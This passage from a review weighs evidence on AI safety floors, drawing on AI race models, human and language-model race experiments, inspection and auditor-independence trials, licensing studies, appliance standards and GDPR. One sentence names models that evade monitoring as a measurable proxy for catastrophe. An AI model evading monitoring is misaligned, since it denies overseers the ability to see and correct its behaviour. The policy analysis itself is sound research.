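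In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If *g* rises to 0.75, the cutoffs halve, and firms facing a hazard of 0.4 can sustain a safe pace that they could not sustain before. In Gan's model, more productive safety research makes labs race harder. The difference comes from what each model assumes about safe speeds. Fudenberg and Koh let firms advance without any danger as long as they stay behind the safety threshold, so firms gain less by crossing the threshold when it advances faster. Gan's model has no such threshold, and better safety makes hurrying less dangerous. A floor that forces more safety research could therefore slow a race or speed it up, depending on whether the research produces methods that make some level of capability truly safe.

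Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide a new model until deployment can race for months before its rival notices, and it keeps the lead afterwards. In the middle range, the safe pace lasts only if that delay is short (at least when λ never rises above the upper cutoff). Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms would benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress. This gives disclosure laws a use that the earlier models leave out, but only if rivals learn the results, because a confidential report to a regulator wouldn't by itself reassure a competitor.

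### Races in which a rule does harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability *p*. (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* studies a related race with human players.)

In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. If all developers are unsafe, they finish *s* times as fast but lose their winnings with probability *p*, so universal safety is better than universal unsafety when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But a safe developer loses the race to any unsafe one, so safe behavior spreads only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). For *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

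A floor helps between the two thresholds, 33 and 78 percent, where developers would all be better off acting safely but drift toward unsafe behavior. Above 78 percent they act safely without a floor, and below 33 percent a floor holds back progress worth the risk. Han and colleagues also find that in very long races, where steady income matters more than the prize, encouraging some risk-taking can raise welfare.

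These results count only losses to the racers. Suppose each disaster also causes outsiders nine times the developer's loss. The total loss is then ten times as large, and the risk above which universal safety is better falls from 33 percent to 3.3 percent. The warning about holding back harmless progress is therefore reasonable for a faulty shopping assistant, but much weaker for the catastrophes that the frontier AI laws address.

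Later papers examine incentives that do less harm in low-risk races. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that rewarding careful developers can sometimes encourage safety without the lost innovation that strong punishment causes. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes another solution, punishing developers for unsafe behavior only if they had voluntarily promised to be safe. The American state laws similarly hold large developers to their own frameworks, but they require those developers to have one.

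### More firms and open publication

In most of these models, more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety toward speed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) Above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a disaster caused by a rival would hit them anyway.

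This changes the earlier argument about entry. In Gan's main case, going from three labs to two lowers risk from 75 to 53 percent, about as much as a 25 percent safety share does. A floor whose fixed costs drove one lab out could therefore reduce risk even if the remaining labs became no more careful. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when there are few firms, giving each one more resources lowers the risk of disaster. A floor whose paperwork took staff and money away from safety work could therefore raise the risk.

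The exceptions come from particular assumptions:

- **What teams know.** In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, let each team know only its own capability, with *e* = 0.5. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent when µ = 1, but lowers it from 3.0 to 1.3 percent when µ = 5. Only weak teams cut corners in this version, and when capability matters a lot, a weak team rarely beats four others.
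- **How much danger a new lab adds.** Gan's main case keeps total hazard the same at a given research share, however many labs there are. If each lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, individual labs may slow down as others join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, up to five labs.
- **What a rival's release reveals.** Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, let firms learn from each other's releases. When private testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to go first, so competition can also make firms too slow.

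The models disagree more sharply about openness. In Gan's model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would slow down to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. A lab that keeps its research separate gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the added hazard. Sharing research reduces its share of the benefit to a third as well. Choi and colleagues, however, find that firms with similar technologies are more likely to release prematurely. If a firm's own model is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the firm has more business to gain by releasing first.

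Gan assumes that shared findings make everyone finish together, while Choi and colleagues let firms with similar technology choose different release dates. Real publication is closer to the second assumption, since companies publish late and keep some of their work private. Gan acknowledges both the delays and the secrecy, and adds that published findings reach foreign rivals.

Disclosing a lab's capabilities is different from disclosing its methods. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about capabilities raises risk. With two teams and µ and *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when teams don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, and 67 percent when they know everyone's, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions. Teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond at any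 time, so each knows that a sudden sprint would start a race, and openness helps them hold back.

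## Controlled experiments on racing, inspection and auditing

Race models assume that developers cut safety to get ahead of one another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in such a race and paid them according to the result. No published experiment seems to have added a safety floor to a race like this. The best experimental evidence on floors comes from a laboratory market and field trials of inspections and audits in older industries.

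### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved their company one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The company that went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

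Unsafe choices exposed only the winner to a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment, for a winner who had always chosen unsafe, and half that for a winner who had chosen unsafe half the time. The table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Average points each if both are always safe | Average points each if both are always unsafe | Average points for one unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe |
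|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A player can beat a rival who is always safe by making a single unsafe choice, which carries little risk, so undercutting is very tempting. But when the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, two players who are always safe earn far more than two who are always unsafe. A floor that forced both to be safe would then help them, much as it helps the teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, it would slightly reduce their earnings.

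The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. Participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and the data are consistent with a true difference of at most about six percentage points in either direction. In the researchers' evolutionary model, at its main setting, unsafe play falls from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. This mismatch is a reason to distrust the sharp thresholds that such models produce.

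The risk in this game works more like liability than like a floor, because the penalty comes only afterwards. Raising the expected penalty by half changed nothing, which is modest evidence against relying on liability alone in a race. The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, and participants in it chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. This group also differed in other ways. For example, 69 percent were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. The difference in behavior isn't statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

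After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. In one regression the odds were 2.4 times as high, which would raise a player's chance of choosing unsafe from 50 percent to 70 percent. The estimate is less than half as large, and just misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), in a model that includes a separate baseline rate of unsafe choices for each pair. Some pairs may have been unsafe throughout, without either player reacting much to the other.

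The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen safe, a player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe (*p* = 0.048 in one version of the regression and 0.113 in another). Players who had just chosen unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

If unsafe choices provoke unsafe choices, a floor that binds both rivals would prevent harm from the first developer's shortcut and from any shortcut it provokes, while a single uncovered rival could weaken the others' restraint. But the experiment didn't randomly assign opponents' choices, so it can't establish that one player's choice caused the other's. No treatment imposed a floor either, so players couldn't obey one, evade it or leave. Setbacks also hurt only the winner, so players didn't have to consider harm to outsiders.

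### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 56 percent for people.

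Individual models also played much more uniformly than people did. A clustering program sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but apparently for different reasons. In statistical models that predicted the next choice, the opponent's last choice carried 48 percent of the weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

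Changing a prompt to describe a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time.

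A simulated floor could therefore succeed or fail depending on which model a researcher picked and how the prompt described the companies. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) comes closest to including regulation, with language-model agents playing developers, users and regulators. The paper acknowledges that real companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules, and that compliance may win them customers. Its game includes neither effect, so it can't show whether displacement would outweigh the benefits of a rule.

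### A laboratory market with a floor

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), a well-known market experiment, includes something very like a floor. It studied markets in which the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer doesn't, as in car repair. A dishonest mechanic can do a cheap repair that doesn't fix the car, do an expensive one that the car doesn't need, or charge for work he didn't do.

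The experiment, with 936 participants, compared several remedies. Under "liability", a seller had to provide a treatment good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Despite its name, this rule was a perfectly enforced floor, because it ruled out inadequate work instead of making sellers pay for it afterwards. Under "verifiability", buyers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers couldn't bill for a different one. Other versions let buyers recognize sellers from earlier rounds, so that sellers could build a reputation, or made sellers compete for customers.

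In theory, either liability or verifiability should be enough to make such a market efficient. Verifiability should work because a seller can set prices that earn the same profit on both treatments, and buyers can then see that the seller has no reason to choose the wrong one. In the experiment, liability made a large difference, but neither verifiability nor reputation helped much. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient.

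This favors a floor over disclosure when buyers can't judge what they need, and it suggests that reputation may protect AI customers less well than Shapiro's model implies. However, participants couldn't break the floor, whereas real governments have to inspect for compliance. Participants also couldn't move their business to a market without a floor, and bad work hurt only the buyer.

### What inspections achieve

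*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that officials had picked at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The published 95 percent confidence intervals, which appear to be on a logarithmic scale, correspond to declines of about 2 to 16 percent in injuries and 8 to 40 percent in costs. The researchers found no evidence of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or survival of the businesses.

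The study is slightly weaker than its title suggests. According to a US Department of Labor review, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers didn't know the full list from which officials had drawn the inspected firms, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on the random list. For these reasons, the department rates the causal evidence as moderate, but it notes that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

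*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study, supports the result using a federal program that allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9 percent. The agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most, and nearly as many by choosing those likely to have the most injuries.

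Both studies measure the effect of enforcing a safety floor that already applied to every firm. Uninspected firms had to obey the same laws, so comparing them with inspected firms can't show whether those laws kept new firms out or pushed dangerous work elsewhere. The survival finding means that an inspection didn't noticeably drive firms out of business, but it doesn't show that the laws as a whole were harmless to them.

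More inspections don't always improve compliance much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspection at randomly chosen industrial plants. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs field trials, the experiment also spread the added inspections at random across the treated plants, so the regulator could not choose where they went. An earlier version of the paper reports that treated plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for violations, but compliance rose only slightly.

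The researchers suspect that the program's inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants. Counting inspections or citations would have made the program look like a success, and anyone who judges an AI law by the number of audits it leads to could make the same mistake.

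With about five frontier developers, a regulator can inspect all of them but has to choose what to examine inside each one. An inspector who spends a week on the documents for a public chatbot could miss a more capable model that the company uses only for its own research.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat also relies on private auditors to measure pollution at its dirtier plants. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

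Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly placed about half of the plants in a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant.
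- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Late in the second year, independent engineers repeated readings in both groups so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 85% | 56% |
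| Reformed system | 67% | 62% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, or 23 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 points. Some auditing firms worked under the old and reformed systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant wasn't its paying client. The drop therefore wasn't caused by better auditors joining the reformed system.

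Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants in a survey about six months after the last audits. The difference was statistically significant for water pollution but not for air pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from very dirty plants that cut their emissions but stayed above the legal limit. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

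The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much choosing the auditor mattered compared with paying more or repeating the measurements. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but this comparison is over time, not randomized. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. For example, without repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher pay and a bribe.

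### From hundreds of plants to a handful of AI developers

The audit experiment probably applies best to AI, because the same conflict of interest arises in any industry where companies hire their own auditors. The conflict could be even worse in AI, because auditors have fewer potential clients. In the study's first year, 42 firms audited the plants in Gujarat, and an auditor that lost one client could look for another among hundreds. An auditor that annoyed one frontier AI developer might lose a fifth of its possible market.

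The remedy would cost little compared with the developers' budgets. A regulator could charge each developer a fee, choose the auditor itself and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. In Gujarat it made sense to recheck one reading in five, but there are so few AI developers that a second team could repeat some of the tests at every company every year.

Repeating a test establishes less in AI than in pollution control, however. A second engineer who samples a chimney measures the emissions that the law limits. A second team that reruns a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons can confirm that the developer reported its score honestly, but may miss the same dangers as the first team if the test doesn't cover them. The Gujarat reform would therefore make AI auditors more truthful without improving their tests.

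The inspection results are harder to apply to AI developers. The firms in the California study each had a single workplace, and an inspector may have pointed out hazards the owner overlooked. A frontier developer usually knows more about its models than any inspector, so an inspection would have to work mainly by threatening penalties or by forcing managers to look at problems their own staff had already found.

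Nobody could repeat these studies on AI catastrophes. The 9 percent drop in the federal study implies about 27 serious injuries per workplace over five years, enough for researchers to detect a modest change. Suppose that each of five AI developers has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster, and that a floor halves it. The chance of seeing no disaster in 20 years would be 37 percent without the floor and 61 percent with it, so 20 years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the floor worked. Researchers would have to study more frequent events, such as failed safeguards or models that evade monitoring, and hope that whatever reduces those also reduces disasters. They could at least randomize within companies, for example by choosing at random which safeguards an outside team attacks.

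Honest audits also reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to act on bad results. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.005 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. With a fine that small, an accurate report of a violation might not change much unless it also alarmed customers, investors or the courts.

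## What floors did to quality and entry in other markets

Inspection studies can't measure the effect of a law itself, and states don't adopt laws at random. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, comparing places, firms or periods in which a rule happened to apply with those in which it didn't.

### How a natural experiment isolates a rule's effect

Suppose deaths in childbirth fall from 700 to 600 per 100,000 births in states that start licensing midwives, and from 690 to 640 in states that don't. The rate fell by 100 in the states with licensing, but it also fell by 50 in the others, perhaps because medicine improved everywhere, so the best estimate of the law's effect is the remaining 50. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

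The subtraction works only if deaths would have fallen equally in both groups without the law. That may be false if a state passed the law as part of a wider health campaign, or if deaths there were already falling faster. The law may also affect the comparison group, for example if a company redesigns its product for the whole country to satisfy one state. It may also change how people record the outcome, since a midwife who could lose her license over a death has a reason to blame it on something else.

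Researchers can test for some of these problems by looking at trends before the law and at outcomes the law shouldn't have changed. This is harder when a law takes effect for everyone on the same day, because that leaves no obvious comparison group.

### Licensing midwives saved lives

The best evidence that a floor can improve safety comes from American midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began requiring midwives to hold a license. Some of these laws required very little. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, while California required them to graduate from a midwifery school and pass an exam.

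Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or about 44 per 100,000 births when the average was 648. The standard errors imply a range of roughly 3 to 12 percent. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War, so that drop would mean about 18 percent fewer deaths among their patients.

The result passes most of the obvious checks. Maternal deaths weren't already falling faster in the states that were about to pass a law. Deaths from tetanus, influenza and infections unrelated to childbirth didn't fall, as they should have if a general improvement in hygiene or public health had caused the drop. Doctors of the time often hid deaths in childbirth by writing other causes on death certificates, but deaths attributed to those causes didn't rise.

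One reason for doubt is that midwives were losing patients to doctors. By 1935 they attended only 11 to 13 percent of births, yet the estimated effect for the years after 1919 is about 6 percent. If better midwifery explained all of it, licensing would have had to prevent nearly half of the deaths among midwives' patients by the mid-1930s. Anderson and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate nearly that large for trained midwives, so this is possible, but something else may also have improved in those states. The city-level results are also less robust. Licensing appears to have cut deaths in cities by 19 to 22 percent, but the estimate drops to 6.7 percent, and is only weakly significant, once each city is allowed its own long-term trend.

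Deaths fell by about 9 percent in towns and cities, where officials by many accounts enforced the laws more strictly, and by under 4 percent in the countryside, though the difference could be due to chance. Even the least demanding laws reduced deaths by about 5 percent, so a short course in washing hands, avoiding forceps and knowing when to call a doctor was apparently enough to help.

Anderson and colleagues found no sign that licensing reduced the number of trained midwives. The number of women who told the census they were midwives rose slightly, although the increase could be due to chance. The census missed most untrained attendants, usually relatives or neighbors, so nobody knows whether the total number of people delivering babies fell.

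Later studies of health workers found much smaller benefits, or none. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), as described by Anderson and colleagues, found that Air Force recruits who grew up in states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no healthier teeth than other recruits, although there was some evidence of higher prices. Kiser (2024) found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent in states that adopted modern laws licensing midwives who aren't nurses, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. These laws gave women more providers to choose from, whereas the early midwife laws were meant to remove untrained midwives.

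### Child care improved mostly where parents were richer

American states limit the number of children per worker in child-care centers, and many also set educational requirements for staff. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets*, followed centers and local markets as states changed these rules. They could therefore compare each market with itself over time and use other states to track national trends.

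Tighter rules reduced the number of child care centers but improved care, as Anderson and colleagues also note in their survey of earlier work. Allowing one fewer child per worker cut the number of centers by about a tenth. Centers closed mostly in poorer areas, while care improved mostly in richer ones. A likely reason is that well-off parents could pay for the extra staff, while centers with poorer customers could not raise their fees enough to cover it.

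Hotz and Xiao judged quality partly by whether a center was accredited by a national body. Accreditation reflects how a center operates, which may not match how well the children do. States may also tighten their rules when parents are already demanding better care. The quality gain the study found does not account for children who ended up outside regulated care.

Schools show a similar split. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 study by Larsen, which found that stricter teacher licensing improved quality mainly in high-income areas. The paper adds that research on stricter licensing rarely finds positive results of any kind, and it lists studies of electricians, contractors, accountants and Uber drivers that found no effect on quality or a negative one.

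### Home services: higher prices and no happier customers

Farronato and colleagues studied a website where Americans request quotes for jobs such as painting or renovation. Their data cover more than a million requests over at least eight months. They scored how strict each state's licensing rules were for each occupation, based on the education, training and other qualifications required, then compared similar jobs under strict and lenient rules.

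Where the rules were stricter, fewer professionals bid for each job and prices were higher. Customers didn't give better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. In the version published four years later, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion and add that stricter rules didn't increase demand.

This comparison is between states rather than before and after a change in the law, so strict states may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. More seriously, as the 2020 paper acknowledges, customers can't rate defects they can't see. Someone whose new wiring will start a fire in five years may give the electrician five stars today. The paper also warns that its measures ignore harm to other people and that the data may be too few to detect very rare, costly mistakes. Licensing electricians should prevent these harms, so the study is weak evidence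 about safety, though it is good evidence about prices.

The same paper contains a cleaner test of whether customers care about licenses. A professional could upload proof of a license, and the site displayed a badge after checking it, typically about six days later. The length of the delay was close to random. A professional's chance of being hired didn't change noticeably when the badge appeared, though it did jump when they received a first review. In a separate survey, fewer than 1 percent of people who had recently hired someone named licensing among their top three reasons for the choice.

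Customers may assume that everyone on the site has a license. Whether or not they do, a careful firm gained little by proving that it met the legal minimum. AI developers may also gain little by advertising their compliance to customers who can already try the product and read reviews of it.

### What licensing costs overall

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to add up the gains and losses from licensing across many occupations. They compared occupations that some states license and others don't, and used wages, working hours and employment to infer how customers valued licensing. Licensing makes an occupation more expensive to enter, which reduces the number of workers and raises prices. If it also improves the work enough, customers will want more of it despite the higher price, and employment needn't fall.

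Employment fell. Customers valued the improvement at about 80 percent of the increase in price, and higher wages covered only about 60 percent of workers' cost of getting a license. Together, workers and customers lost 12 percent of the value they got from the occupation. Workers bore 70 percent of this loss, which is surprising if licensing exists to enrich them. Workers who already had a license when the rule took effect may still have gained, since they would have received the higher wages without paying the full cost of entry.

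The estimate covers only occupations that some states license and others don't. The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* points out that it therefore provides little information about medicine and law, which every state licenses. The average may thus exclude the floors with the strongest safety case.

It also counts only benefits that customers will pay for. Customers lose about 20 cents for each extra dollar they spend, which is 30 percent of the total loss, so the total is very roughly 67 cents. A license would be worthwhile if it prevented more than roughly 67 cents' worth of harm to other people per extra dollar spent. That seems unlikely for hairdressers but quite possible for electricians who work in apartment buildings.

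### Appliance standards and Ronnen's prediction

Ronnen's model predicts that a floor will lead the better firm to improve its product and charge less for it. The US Department of Energy has set minimum efficiency standards for household appliances since 1987. These standards are a fair test of the prediction because a few large manufacturers dominate the market, design costs are high, and a laboratory can measure a machine's energy use before it goes on sale.

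Brucal and Roberts (2019), in *Do energy efficiency standards hurt consumers?*, examined American appliance sales from 2001 to 2011. Standards for clothes washers became stricter during those years. Clothes dryers, room air conditioners and refrigerators served as comparisons because their standards did not change at the same times. To separate changes in price from changes in quality, they used price indices that account for improvements in the machines.

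Washer prices fell and quality rose, especially when the standards became stricter. Washers also improved in ways the standards didn't require, such as convenience and saving space, which fits Ronnen's idea that firms look for new ways to stand out. Spurlock (2013) and Houde and Spurlock (2015) studied the same standards and also found that washers got better while average prices fell or stayed level.

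In Ronnen's model, prices fall because rivals undercut each other. Brucal and Roberts instead attribute much of the fall to innovation that the standards prompted within each company, whose new models took sales from its older ones. The results therefore support Ronnen's prediction of lower prices but not the mechanism behind it.

Even the link to the standards isn't certain. Brucal and Roberts saw new dryers displacing old ones in the same way, although dryers had no new standard at the time. Stores often sell washers and dryers as matching pairs, so manufacturers may have redesigned dryers to match their new washers. But laundry machines may also have been improving for some other reason. The criteria for Energy Star, a voluntary efficiency label, changed during the period too, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the legal minimum.

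### Entry after the EU's data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set a floor for privacy when it took effect in May 2018. Among other things, it required app developers to ask permission before using people's data for targeted advertising, and to let users see, correct and erase the data held on them. Its requirements were fairly new to many small developers and applied to companies of every size, so it is useful for examining whether a floor keeps newcomers out.

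In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of why people use apps and why developers launch them, the researchers estimated that GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

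That benefit leaves out any value people place on privacy, which the law was supposed to provide. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that European apps did become less intrusive. A full accounting would have to weigh this privacy gain against the lost apps, which the study doesn't attempt.

The figure for apps leaving the store may also be too high. Kollnig and Binns, in a University of Oxford (2022) response, object that the study has no control condition and lacks a key variable, and they think other changes in the Play Store may explain the exits better. For example, Google can remove apps that break its own rules, and a mass removal in the same months would look like an effect of the law. A single mass removal wouldn't explain why the number of new apps stayed low, although stricter admission rules might. The direction of the effect on entry is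 believable, but its exact size is unreliable.

GDPR also affected the vendors that supply websites with tools for tasks such as advertising and counting visitors. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked these vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly among vendors that handle personal data.

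Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg also found that both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Websites may have dropped vendors because they feared fines, then gone back to them when regulators issued few. If so, the market recovered partly because the floor had become weaker, and stricter enforcement would have kept both the privacy gain and the concentration.

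### When quality rose and when it didn't

| Market | Rules before the change | Effect on quality | Effect on firms and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives | None | 7–8% fewer maternal deaths | No sign of fewer trained midwives |
| Child care | Looser staffing rules | Better, mainly in richer areas | Fewer centers, mainly in poorer areas |
| Home services | Varied by state (no before-and-after comparison) | No gain that customers noticed | Fewer bidders, higher prices |
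| Clothes washers | Looser efficiency standard | Better | Lower prices |
| Phone apps | Weaker privacy rules | Less intrusive | Half as many new apps; a disputed number of exits |
| Website vendors | Weaker privacy rules | Less data sharing at first | More concentration, which mostly faded within months |

Low initial quality largely explains why midwife licensing succeeded. Many attendants had no training, half of maternal deaths came from an infection that clean hands could often prevent, and the missing knowledge was cheap to teach. Dentists in the lenient states already had licenses and years of schooling, so stricter requirements added cost without fixing much. A floor probably does most of its good by enforcing basic precautions that some sellers skip.

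Quality also rose where someone could measure it. Washers had to pass an energy test, so manufacturers had to build better machines to comply. Licensing rules for home services usually regulate training instead, and a contractor can complete the required hours without doing better work. Measurement also affects what studies can detect. Economists could find the effect of midwife licensing because states counted deaths, but nobody kept a comparable count of the hidden faults that contractors leave behind. When a study finds no improvement in something hard to see, the floor may have failed or the study may have missed its effect.

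The evidence on enforcement is more limited. It comes mainly from the gap between town and country in the midwife study and the quick recovery of the website vendors. Both suggest that a floor changes behavior roughly to the extent that firms expect officials to enforce it.

Costs and benefits didn't always go together. Licensing midwives saved lives without visibly reducing the number of midwives, and washers became better and cheaper, while home-services customers paid more for work they rated no higher. How much a floor raises prices or concentration therefore doesn't show whether it improves safety.

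### Which of these markets resemble AI

Frontier AI most resembles appliance manufacturing in its structure. Both have a few large companies that spend heavily on design and regularly replace their products, so AI companies could treat a stricter standard as one more requirement for the next model. The comparison is much weaker on measurement, because an efficiency test reproduces what a washer does in a home, while no test covers everything a powerful model might do after release.

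The firms that build applications on other companies' models are more like the app developers. Many are tiny, they can start quickly, and the cost of a lawyer or an audit could stop them from starting. The GDPR results are therefore a serious warning for any AI law that covers these firms regardless of size. The results are less relevant to the state frontier AI laws, which impose their heavier duties only on large developers.

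AI has more in common with midwifery in 1900 than with dentistry today because it has been unregulated. If some frontier developers still neglect precautions that others have found cheap and effective, such as basic protection against model theft, a law requiring those precautions could do a lot of good even if it required little else. For the worst dangers, though, AI has no equivalent of midwives washing their hands. Developers don't yet have a reliable way to make a very capable model safe, so a floor can't spread one through the industry.

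Home services are the least comparable to catastrophic risk, because their customers judged only what they experienced themselves. Midwifery is the only one of these markets where researchers measured deaths directly, but the people in danger were the midwives' own patients. None of the studies measured a floor's effect on rare disasters that mostly harm outsiders, which the frontier AI laws are mainly meant to prevent.

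## Where risk went when other industries were regulated

Most of the studies above measured what happened inside the regulated market. Hotz and Xiao, for example, counted child-care centers but didn't follow the children who stopped attending them. To learn whether a floor lowered total risk, researchers also have to follow activity that left the regulated market. Customers may turn to suppliers the rule doesn't cover, and firms may move work to places where it doesn't apply or shrink or split up to stay below the size at which it takes effect.

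Some studies of displacement report an offset, the share of the safety gain at covered firms that is canceled by extra harm elsewhere. Total risk falls as long as the offset is below 100 percent. The break-even share is the share of work that would have to move to cancel the whole gain. If work that moves to a new location becomes as hazardous as the work already done there, the offset equals the share of work that moved divided by the break-even share. For example, if the break-even share is 23 percent, moving 10 percent of the work would cancel about 43 percent of the gain.

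### Children priced out of day care

*Accidents Will Happen?* (Currie and Hotz, 2001) studied injuries to young children in the United States from 1983 to 1998, when the number of states requiring at least some head caregivers to have a high school education rose from 26 to 50. The study used national death records, which include children who had left regulated care, and a survey in which mothers reported accidents that needed medical attention.

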